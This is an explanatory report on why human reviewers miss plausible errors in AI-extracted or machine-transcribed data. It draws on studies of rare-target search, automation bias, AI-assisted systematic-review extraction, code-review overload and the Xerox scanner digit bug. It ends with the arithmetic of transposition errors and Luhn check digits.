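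The spreadsheet experiments probably overstate what a skim would find, because the participants knew they were looking for errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), the experimenter also took steps to prevent hasty inspection. Even so, the 60 students in that experiment found only 63% of the eight planted errors when working alone, and they were overconfident about how well they had done.

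The same students then met in groups of three, which raised the detection rate to 83%. The groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

If every error had been equally hard to find and the students had worked independently, three of them would together have missed about 5% of the errors (0.37³). The groups missed more, which suggests that students tended to miss the same errors. Still, the groups gained most on the errors that individuals found hardest, as *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) also reports.

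### Verifying a language model's extractions

The results so far give little reason to trust checking a table by eye, but a large study of data extraction was more encouraging. Systematic reviews combine the evidence from all the studies on a question, so researchers have to copy many details from each study into a table. In a conventional review, two people do this independently, or one person extracts the data and another verifies them, according to slides hosted by the EPPI Centre, a research centre in London. Up to 63% of the studies in systematic reviews have at least one extraction error, according to the same slides.

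In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of data extraction within six ongoing reviews, which yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In the first method, a version of Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. In the second, people did all the work. According to the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced a value judged the differences, and the reference standard was a more thorough human extraction.

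| | Claude, verified by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the correct data captured | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted values that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |

Claude with a human verifier was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The difference in major errors was too small to be meaningful, since the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (2.2% to 2.8% with Claude, 2.4% to 3.1% without it). Both methods still left many errors. If the percentages apply to all 9,341 items, the verified extractions contained about 840 errors, including some 230 major ones, or three to four major errors per study.

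Missing items were the most common of these errors in both arms, and only 0.8% of the values that Claude and its verifier did extract were incorrect. A gap in a fixed table is visible, but the verifier may not be able to tell whether the study omitted the information or the model overlooked it. To find out, the verifier would have to search the whole article, which takes much longer than checking a number against a known passage.

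Several things may explain why verification looks better in this study than in Barchard and Pace's experiment. The people here were working on real reviews and had a professional reason to get the data right, whereas the undergraduates were completing an exercise. The verifiers were also checking somebody else's work rather than their own typing. Finally, Gartlehner and colleagues compared verification with a human process that was itself wrong 11% of the time, while Barchard and Pace compared visual checking with double entry, which leaves almost no typing errors, and with no check at all.

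Much of the accuracy may also have come from Claude's first extraction, before anybody verified it. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, describes an earlier test in its training slides. Claude extracted 16 items from each of ten published trials and got 96.3% of the 160 right. It missed four, rounded one figure wrongly and invented the data for one treatment group. Those ten articles were a convenience sample and may have been easier than the 63 studies, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But if the first extraction is good, the final table will be good even when the verifier finds very little.

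If a model gets 90% of the items right and the verifier finds 10% of the errors, the verified table will be 91% accurate. If the model gets 70% right and the verifier finds 70% of the errors, the table will also be 91% accurate. A reader therefore can't work out the verifier's detection rate from the final accuracy or from the comparison with the human-only arm. Gartlehner and colleagues' study supports using a language model with a human verifier for this kind of work, but it doesn't show that people are good at finding the model's errors.

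The study used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024. In June 2026, another team posted the protocol for a new comparison of the same two approaches, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*. A newer model may well make fewer errors, but reviewers could also catch a smaller share of them if the remaining errors are harder to see. Laban and colleagues found that stronger models tend to corrupt content where weaker ones delete it, which suggests this could happen.

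## Why careful reviewers pass plausible errors

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, which can make each one harder to notice. A reviewer may also trust a system because it has usually been right, mistake good presentation for accuracy, stop looking after finding one mistake, or have too much to read. Several of these usually happen at once in real reviews, but experiments can separate some of them.

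### Rare errors

People who search for something rare often miss it even when it is in plain view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, raised this problem for jobs such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In experiments of this kind, people look at hundreds of pictures and say whether each contains a target, while researchers vary how many of them do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in a mock baggage-screening task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when only one picture in ten contains one.

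Training doesn't stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which experts missed 30% of cancers in their clinical setting, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. The analyst's table has five plausible errors per 1,000 cells, so they are about as rare.

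One type of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the same way, the analyst finds a blank or garbled cell every few minutes but may never notice a plausible error.

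How precisely people know what they are looking for also matters. In an experiment described in *How did I miss that?*, participants searched simultaneously for particular items and for anything in certain broader categories. When the category targets were rarer, participants missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the particular items. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common. Someone checking the analyst's table for any wrong number is likewise searching for a target that is very broadly defined and rare.

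These experiments resemble checking an output against its source more than reading the output alone. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a knife in an X-ray image. A reviewer who compares 5,742 in the table with 5,472 in the report can see the mismatch just as easily, but nothing in the table alone shows that the number is wrong.

### When a value is suspicious enough to check

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why the rarity of errors matters. Wrong values look a little more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to decide how suspicious a value must look to justify opening the report.

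The likelihood ratio L measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability that a wrong value would look this suspicious, divided by the probability that a correct one would. If one in 20 wrong values looks this suspicious, but only one in 200 correct values does, L is 10.

Let p be the share of values that are wrong. Checking a value is worthwhile if the expected cost of missing an error is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, which means checking a value that turns out to be correct:

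p·L·(cost of a miss) > (1 − p)·(cost of a false alarm)

Solving for L gives the threshold:

L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

In the running example, 0.5% of the values are wrong, so the first fraction is 0.995/0.005, or 199. Suppose a miss costs $200 and a false alarm costs $2, because the analyst must interrupt the read-through to find the right page. The threshold is then 199/100, or about 2, and a reviewer who uses it checks any value with at least a 1% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who treats both mistakes as equally bad uses a threshold of 199 and checks a value only if it is more likely wrong than right.

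How much this changes the result depends on how far the wrong values stand out. Suppose that suspicion is normally distributed for both right and wrong values, with the same spread, but averages two standard deviations higher for the wrong ones. The table shows the outcome for 2,000 values, ten of them wrong.

| | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values found, out of 10 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
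| False alarms, out of 1,990 correct values | 178 | 0.3 |
| Cost of misses | $512 | $1,900 |
| Cost of false alarms | $356 | Less than $1 |

The second reviewer almost never raises a false alarm, which can look like good judgement, but misses nearly every error. The first reviewer is wrong in 96% of the checks and still saves about $1,000. The lower threshold requires about 185 checks, or about six hours at two minutes each. The analyst has only four hours, so must use a somewhat higher threshold than costs alone would justify.

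By this formula, suspicion is useless when wrong values look exactly like correct ones. L is then 1 for every cell, which is below the threshold of 2, so the analyst would check nothing and miss every error. But if a check costs only $0.50, the threshold falls to about 0.5, and even a value that looks ordinary is worth checking. This agrees with the earlier calculation that checking every cell pays at that price.

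In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, participants found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Telling a reviewer that missed errors have serious consequences may therefore help without fully offsetting the errors' rarity.

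People can miss rare targets even with a well-chosen threshold. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many misses to people ending their search before they have looked at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention. A reviewer whose eyes or mind skipped a cell never judged how suspicious it was, so a lower threshold would not have helped.

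### What helps people find rare errors

Many obvious remedies fail. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets more often, and splitting the display in two or showing people which areas they hadn't looked at didn't reduce it. Recording participants on video, a mild form of accountability, improved detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Studies of adding a second searcher have had mixed results.

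Making targets temporarily common works better. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and the only one that helped was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were frequent and participants learned whether they had been right. Participants then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A reviewer can accept quite a few extra false alarms if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

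Becker and colleagues tested a similar method on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. In every condition, 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In the experimental conditions, the students also saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either in one block halfway through or scattered among the ordinary ones. Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

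In a second experiment, students looked for a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. In a third, eye tracking suggested that the extra displays directed attention towards shapes like the ones they contained, without making people inspect more items.

Planting errors in a table could therefore keep reviewers alert, but only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. Planting blanks will make reviewers good at finding blanks. The sixty blank and garbled cells in the analyst's table might even do harm by drawing attention to empty spaces and odd characters, though nobody in these experiments was reviewing a table. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also gives less reason to expect the method to work, since inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

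Changing the question may also avoid the problem. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which participants had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the effect of rarity, but the effect returned in a later experiment when participants had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

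An analyst could make that second decision by looking up the most doubtful figure for each of the 100 companies instead of judging it by eye. At two minutes each, the lookups would take a little over three hours. They would help only if the wrong figures look at least slightly more doubtful than the rest, and the experiments with letters can't show whether they do.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

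Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result instead of checking it oneself. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain it, because the bias depends on where the result came from. An analyst working alone might choose correctly between the original and restated sales figures in a company's report, yet accept the wrong one when a language model has already entered it.

Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, gives examples from other fields. Physicians have changed correct diagnoses to wrong ones after consulting software, and pilots have followed false alerts that contradicted their instruments. Stein thinks this happens because people who work with a reliable system gradually learn that checking is unnecessary. His article is an opinion essay that credits three AI tools as co-authors, so it is better read as a description of the idea than as evidence for it. Biro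 and colleagues' simulation is consistent with his explanation, since most of the physicians in it rated the drafts trustworthy and missed most of the serious errors.

Checking less as a system improves can be reasonable. A source check was worth about $0.69 per value when 0.5% of values contained a plausible error. If the rate fell to 0.05%, the same check would be worth about $0.07, and a sensible analyst would skip most checks.

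Reviewers usually don't know the error rate. An analyst who has skimmed 50 tables and noticed nothing wrong may conclude that the system is reliable, but would have noticed nothing even if each table contained ten plausible errors. Each error the analyst misses makes the system seem more reliable. Reviewers can judge its reliability fairly only from the values they have compared with their sources.

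*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites studies of features that make people think before accepting advice, or that try to adjust how much they rely on it. These features reduced overreliance but didn't make people better at accepting good answers and rejecting bad ones.

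In signal detection terms, such features lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging an answer without making wrong answers easier to tell from right ones. They may still be worth using if missing an error would do serious harm, because a reviewer who accepts too much benefits from being more suspicious, even if they become equally suspicious of right answers.

A general notice that the tool can make mistakes gives a reviewer no reason to doubt one value rather than another. More specific instructions may work better. In the spreadsheet experiments, students who were specifically warned about clerical errors were much better at finding them than students who weren't, though the two groups came from separate studies.

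### Fluent wording and tidy format

A reader who can't easily judge whether an answer is true may judge its presentation instead. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators rate chatbot answers to a total of 23 questions over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work.

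One question was about the rights of bus passengers whose trip is delayed. Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386, but the researchers found that the longer answer wasn't correspondingly better. Other questions were about things that didn't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said the charter didn't exist, then listed changes UNESCO had supposedly made in the field, and none of the evaluators objected to this speculation.

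All three evaluators belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the experiment, so knowing about the problem didn't protect them from it. But three people are a very small sample. The researchers also didn't compare long and short versions of the same answer, so the evaluators may have valued some of the longer answers for their content.

Zhu and colleagues tested more systematically whether the explanation accompanying a model's answer helps a reader tell if the answer is right. A rater first judges the answer alone, and a second judgement takes the explanation into account. The two judgements together give four groups.

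| Group | The answer is | Judgement of the answer alone | What a helpful explanation would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Wrong | Accept | Expose the error |
| True negative | Wrong | Reject | Leave the error apparent |
| False negative | Right | Reject | Show that the answer is right |
| True positive | Right | Accept | Confirm the answer |

The score for each group is the share of correct judgements when the explanation is present. The researchers call the average of the four scores balanced verifiability:

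v_bal = ¼·(v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

Averaging the groups equally keeps a rater from scoring well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but their v_bal is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the same as for guessing.

The researchers then followed two open models through their training. They tested one, Tulu 3.1 8B, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2% with preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. But in the false-positive group, the share of wrong answers that raters recognised fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

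The drop doesn't establish that cause. The model got fewer problems wrong after preference training, and those it still got wrong were probably harder, so the raters weren't judging the same mistakes before and after. The score also recovered to 0.656 in the final version of the model, and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it rose slightly with preference training, from 0.286 to 0.299.

A comparison of seven models showed a larger difference. On the arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 77.9% of the time, and raters recognised 59.5% of its wrong answers in the false-positive group. DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time, but raters recognised only 7.3% of its wrong answers in that group. More accurate models often had lower v_bal scores on the other tests too. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90.3% of a set of competition problems right and had the highest v_bal on that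 test. The scores for the most accurate models are also based on very few wrong answers.

The more accurate model can still be the safer choice. Even if raters had accepted all of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers, those errors would have made up only 4.1% of its answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, accepted errors made up between 5% and 9% of answers, because it made many more mistakes.

The raters in these comparisons were three AI models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To test whether the models judge as people do, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates review a set of 40 answers to competition problems, ten from each group. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight others with them.

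The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgements, too few to show that explanations do harm, but the explanations clearly didn't help much. The students had some advantages over an ordinary reviewer. Half the answers were wrong, the students had about three minutes for each, and they earned more money for better judgements.

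The AI raters' agreement with the students was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers call this high, but the more common label for such a value is "moderate". The AI raters therefore give a rough indication of how people would respond, and the exact percentages could be quite different for human readers.

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote explanations while keeping the answer the same, which comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation. Tidier explanations didn't reliably help raters recognise wrong answers. Rewriting Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of the arithmetic problems as numbered steps lowered the share of wrong answers recognised in the false-positive group from 0.562 to 0.383, but the same change raised it slightly on the competition problems. Making the least confident answers sound less certain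 had little effect, because the models often didn't have low confidence in their wrong answers.

Two methods did help, and both added information. In the first, a model compared the answer with several other answers to the same problem and used the rewritten explanation to point out where they disagreed. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on the mathematics tests but didn't help consistently with factual questions. In the second, a stronger model checked each factual claim, and the doubtful ones were marked in the rewritten explanation. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on two tests of factual knowledge.

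Straight columns, consistent decimal places and a page reference beside each number can make a table of sales figures look as though somebody has already checked it. But a program can present a wrong figure this way as easily as a correct one.

### The order of checking

Finding an error can make a reviewer less likely to find the next one. In visual search, people who have found one target in a picture are more likely to miss a second, perhaps because the first still occupies some of their attention. The same effect may explain why some of the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment noticed one fault in a formula and missed the other.

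The threshold formula suggests that reviewers should do the opposite and look harder after finding an error. Suppose the analyst finds a misplaced value in one company's row and now thinks that 5% of the other values in that row are wrong. The first fraction in the formula falls from 199 to 19. If a miss is still 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from about 2 to 0.19. The analyst should then look up the rest of the row, including values that look normal.

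Seeing the extracted value before opening the source may also influence what the reviewer reads there. An analyst who has just read 5,742 in the table expects to find it in the report, and may misread 5,472 as a match. If the report has columns for this year and last year, the analyst may also look for the number instead of the right column, and accept it even if it is in the wrong one.

This may be one reason double entry beat visual checking in Barchard and Pace's experiment. Students who typed the data a second time had to read each value from the sheet again, while those who checked by eye could look for the number they had already typed. But double entry also left the comparison to a computer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered.

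Reading the source first takes little or no extra time. The analyst can find sales abroad in the report, say or write down the number, and then look at the table. Oliveira and colleagues took a similar precaution. They had the two analysts in their study evaluate the chatbots' answers before reading what the evaluators had written, so that hindsight wouldn't bias their judgement.

### More output than people can review

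Software companies now have detailed records of what happens when automated output grows faster than the number of reviewers. Programmers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

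Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its starting level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical one had grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
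| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% of a much larger total. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed, since good code may need no comment.

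Trust in AI doesn't seem to explain the decline. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to complete after the first review. Reviewers apparently examined each AI-written change at least as carefully as other changes, but had too many to review.

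Less human review didn't lead to an obvious increase in errors. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But people can only undo or repair errors they notice, so these measures would miss many plausible errors. The study also covers only one company, which wasn't randomly assigned to use AI and had begun to approve some changes automatically.

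Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter in public AI research repositories. AI-written pull requests were typically less likely than others to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among pull requests from contributors the study calls fleet operators, the share with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

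The changes that people do review may receive more attention than before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. An average over only the reviewed changes can therefore make a project's review look good even when many changes receive none.

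Using AI to review the extra output hasn't clearly solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and tested whether those who used AI for review had less difficulty with the volume. The results didn't support the claim that AI review eliminates the difficulty. The survey can't show that AI review is ineffective, because interviews suggested that people turned to AI when they had too much to review.

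He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. An analyst can do the same with a table by recording which cells nobody compared with the reports, so that anyone who uses the table can see which figures still need checking.

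## Checking for changed and swapped digits

A number with one wrong digit usually has the same length and format as the correct one, and is often close to it in value. There are 36 ways to change a single digit of 5,472, and 27 of them alter the number by less than 10%. Swapping two neighbouring digits gives 4,572, 5,742 or 5,427, which are off by about 16%, 5% and 1%. None of these would stand out in a column of sales figures for 100 companies.

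A program that only tests whether a number is within a normal range will miss most changed or swapped digits. *Transcribing historical Canadian weather data* (Slonosky, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes how people typed nearly two million handwritten weather observations from 1768 to 1884 into a database. Because Canadian temperatures vary so much, the software flagged only values below −45 °F or above 100 °F. This check could not catch some of the transcribers' errors, such as typing 37 for 73, or typing 57 for 51 after mistaking the bar of a handwritten five for part of a seven.

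### The Xerox scanners

On 24 July 2013, a Xerox scanner changed the floor areas printed in some of the rooms on a construction plan. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, David Kriesel traces the fault to the machine's image compression. The scanner cut the page image into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, and saved only one patch from each group to use in place of the others. If it grouped a 6 with an 8, the scan could show an 8 where the paper had a 6.

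This method is called pattern matching, and the image format JBIG2 allows it. A safer version also saves the differences between each patch and its replacement, so the original can be rebuilt. According to Kriesel, Xerox seems to have left that step out. Kriesel had switched text recognition off, so it did not cause the errors. The scanner altered the picture itself.

The copies looked clean because each false digit was a sharp image of a real digit. Kriesel could see that the false 8s had the dent in the left side that an 8 has and a 6 lacks. When compression blurs a digit, the reader can see that it is doubtful and check the original, but the false 8s looked plausible.

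Other information on the page exposed the errors. The scanned plan listed one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a cost table, where figures normally ascend, Kriesel noticed an out-of-order 85 that had originally been a 65. He missed a 60 in the same table that had become an 80 until readers of his blog pointed it out, when the scan was already several weeks old.

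Scanning the plan again wouldn't always have revealed the problem. Of the two models Kriesel tried, the WorkCentre 7556 produced different wrong numbers each time, but the WorkCentre 7535 always produced the same ones, so a second scan would have matched the first.

The bug was eight years old by then, and Kriesel cites reseller data suggesting that hundreds of thousands of the affected machines were in use. He reported the problem to Xerox on 25 July, but the support staff had never heard of it. After a week without a solution, he published his findings.

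Some people at Xerox had known about part of the risk. In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel reports that two company representatives told him on 6 August that the "normal" compression setting could substitute characters. One of them, the engineer Francis Tse, pointed out in Xerox's first public statement that a message beside that setting warned of "character substitution errors". Kriesel thought the name "normal" was misleading because users could easily assume the setting was good enough.

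The next day, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would not see the problem with the factory settings, which used a different compression level. Kriesel then found altered numbers at that level too. On 11 August, he reported in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* that none of the machine's three levels was safe, even at a fairly high resolution. Dastin acknowledged a software bug the same day.

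Xerox (2013) continued to describe substitution as unlikely in normal office documents. It attributed the problem to "stress documents", such as pages that had small or hard-to-read print or had been scanned several times. Kriesel objected that the scanners also altered small characters that were perfectly readable on paper. Xerox released the first patches on 22 August, after Kriesel had tested one and found that it worked.

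The patch couldn't repair old scans, because the files contained an image of an 8 and no trace of the 6 it had replaced. Anyone who had thrown the paper away couldn't recover the number. The PDF Association reports that, from March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned federal agencies from using pattern matching for legally relevant scans.

### Digit errors in text recognition

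Developers often judge text recognition programs by their character error rate, roughly the share of characters a program gets wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) objects that this measure treats all character substitutions similarly, regardless of their consequences. Reading 5,472 as 5,742 counts as two wrong characters, the same as two wrong letters in a footnote.

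Even a very low error rate can leave several wrong values. If a program misreads one digit in 1,000 and the errors are independent, about 0.4% of four-digit numbers will contain a wrong digit, or about eight in a table of 2,000.

*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 systems on 859 pages of financial documents. It checked whether each system had preserved 9,481 facts that experts had marked, including 2,930 numbers. Some of the systems were vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. The table compares each system's ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words its output shared with the correct text, with the share of numbers it got right.

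| System | Word overlap | Numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.1% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 83.5% | 52.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5-397B are almost equal in word overlap, but Qwen got more than five times as many numbers wrong. A buyer who compared only the quality of their text would have missed this. MinerU2.5, the best system for numbers, got about 36 of the 2,930 numbers wrong. At that rate, the analyst's table of 2,000 cells would contain about 25 wrong numbers.

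Not all of these would be altered digits, because a number also counts as wrong if the system left it out or lost its minus sign, for example by turning (1,200), an accountant's way of writing −1,200, into 1,200. The researchers don't separate these cases, so the test gives only an upper limit on the rate of digit errors. GPT-4o judged most of the answers, and its judgements agreed completely with a human expert's on 95% of the documents in a small sample.

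The results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that numbers and monetary units are consistently the facts most prone to error. The three weakest systems did worst on numbers, but two of them, GPT-4o and GPT-5, handled monetary units better than most other types of fact. MinerU2.5 did better on numbers than on anything else, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more mistakes with the names of companies and people.

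Experts also checked 306 page outputs from six of the systems for any kind of error. Their results can be used to test whether small flaws, such as wrong punctuation, are a sign of more serious errors on the same page. With Llama 4 Maverick, 28% of the pages with small flaws also had an error in a marked fact, compared with 4% of the pages without them. With MinerU2.5, the figures were 25% and 21%. Each percentage is based on a few dozen pages or fewer, but the MinerU2.5 results suggest that a page without small flaws can still contain a serious error.

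Vision-language models can also replace the text on the page with more likely text, an error that older text recognition doesn't make. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled some words in ordinary documents, such as changing "standard" to "sdanartd", printed them clearly, and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. Traditional text recognition and Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word, but Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the scrambled English words and olmOCR-2-7B restored 59%.

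*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) found the same behaviour in 781 images of misspelt text. Models restored the usual spelling in 16% of readings when two neighbouring letters were swapped, and in 28% when a digit or symbol replaced a letter.

Both experiments tested words, and a number has no correct spelling for a model to restore. A model might still replace a number with one that is more probable in context. If a company's sales were 5,742 last year and the report gives 5,472 for this year, a model could conceivably repeat the earlier figure, but these experiments don't show how often that happens. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that researchers still know little about how such substitutions affect the reliability of transcriptions.

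### The rule of nine

Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Suppose the last two digits of a number are a and b. They contribute 10a + b to its value, and after the swap they contribute 10b + a. The difference is

(10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9·(a − b)

If the pair is k places further to the left, the difference is 10^k times as large, so the size of the error is

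9·|a − b|·10^k

In 5,472, the swapped digits are 4 and 7, one place to the left of the last pair. The error is therefore 9 × 3 × 10, or 270.

This can help the analyst find the wrong number when a total doesn't match. In the earlier example, sales of 3,100 at home and 5,742 abroad together exceed the total of 8,572 by 270, or 9 × 30. If a swap caused this mismatch, the hundreds and tens digits of the wrong number must differ by 3. They differ by 1 in 3,100, by 2 in 8,572 and by 3 in 5,742, so the analyst should look up sales abroad first.

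A mismatch divisible by nine doesn't prove that somebody swapped two digits, because one whole number in nine is divisible by nine anyway. The full formula is a stricter test, because dividing the mismatch by nine must give a single digit, alone or followed only by zeros. Of the numbers from 1 to 999, 111 are divisible by nine, but only 19 pass the stricter test.

Other errors can also produce a multiple of nine:

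- An extra zero turns 5,472 into 54,720, an error of 49,248. Dividing this by nine gives 5,472, the correct number.
- Changing a 0 to a 9 turns 5,402 into 5,492, an error of 90. This looks exactly like a swap of two digits that differ by one.
- Two separate swaps, with errors of 270 and 45 in the same direction, give a mismatch of 315. It is divisible by nine, but the quotient of 35 doesn't identify either pair.

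A swap can also leave a mismatch that isn't a multiple of nine. If a second number in the sum is too high by 6, a mismatch of 270 becomes 276. Rounding can have the same effect, since the parts in a published table may add up to one or two more or less than the total. If the system calculated the total from the wrong parts instead of copying it from the report, there is no mismatch.

A single changed digit affects a total differently from two swapped digits. The Xerox scanner's change of 65 to 85 would make a total wrong by 20, which isn't divisible by nine. A difference of 20 suggests that a tens digit is wrong by two, though a missing item worth 20 would have the same effect.

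### Check digits

Some identifiers, such as payment card numbers, include an extra digit calculated from the others. If somebody mistypes the identifier, the extra digit usually no longer matches the others, and a program can reject the number without knowing the correct one. The calculation has to treat neighbouring digits differently to catch a swap, because a plain sum is the same in any order.

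The Luhn method, which payment cards use, doubles every second digit, starting from the right, and adds up the results. If doubling gives a two-digit number, the method adds its digits together, so 14 becomes 5. For the invented supplier number 4092, the 2 becomes 4, the 9 stays the same, the 0 doubles to 0 and the 4 stays the same. The sum is 17, so the check digit is 3, which brings the sum to 20, a multiple of ten. The full number is 40923.

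If somebody types 40823 instead of 40923, the sum is 19 and the program rejects it. Swapping the first two digits of 40923 gives 04923, which has a sum of 24 and is also rejected. But swapping the 0 and the 9 gives 49023, and the program accepts it because the sum is still 20. The table shows why this swap leaves the sum unchanged.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
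| Value after doubling | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Change | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The ten values in the middle row are all different, so changing one digit always changes the sum by between 1 and 9, and the sum is no longer a multiple of ten. Swapping two neighbours means that one digit is doubled instead of the other. The check misses this only if doubling changes both digits by the same amount, or by amounts that differ by ten. In the bottom row, this is true only of 0 and 9. The Luhn method therefore catches every single-digit error and every swap of two different neighbours except swaps between 09 and 90.

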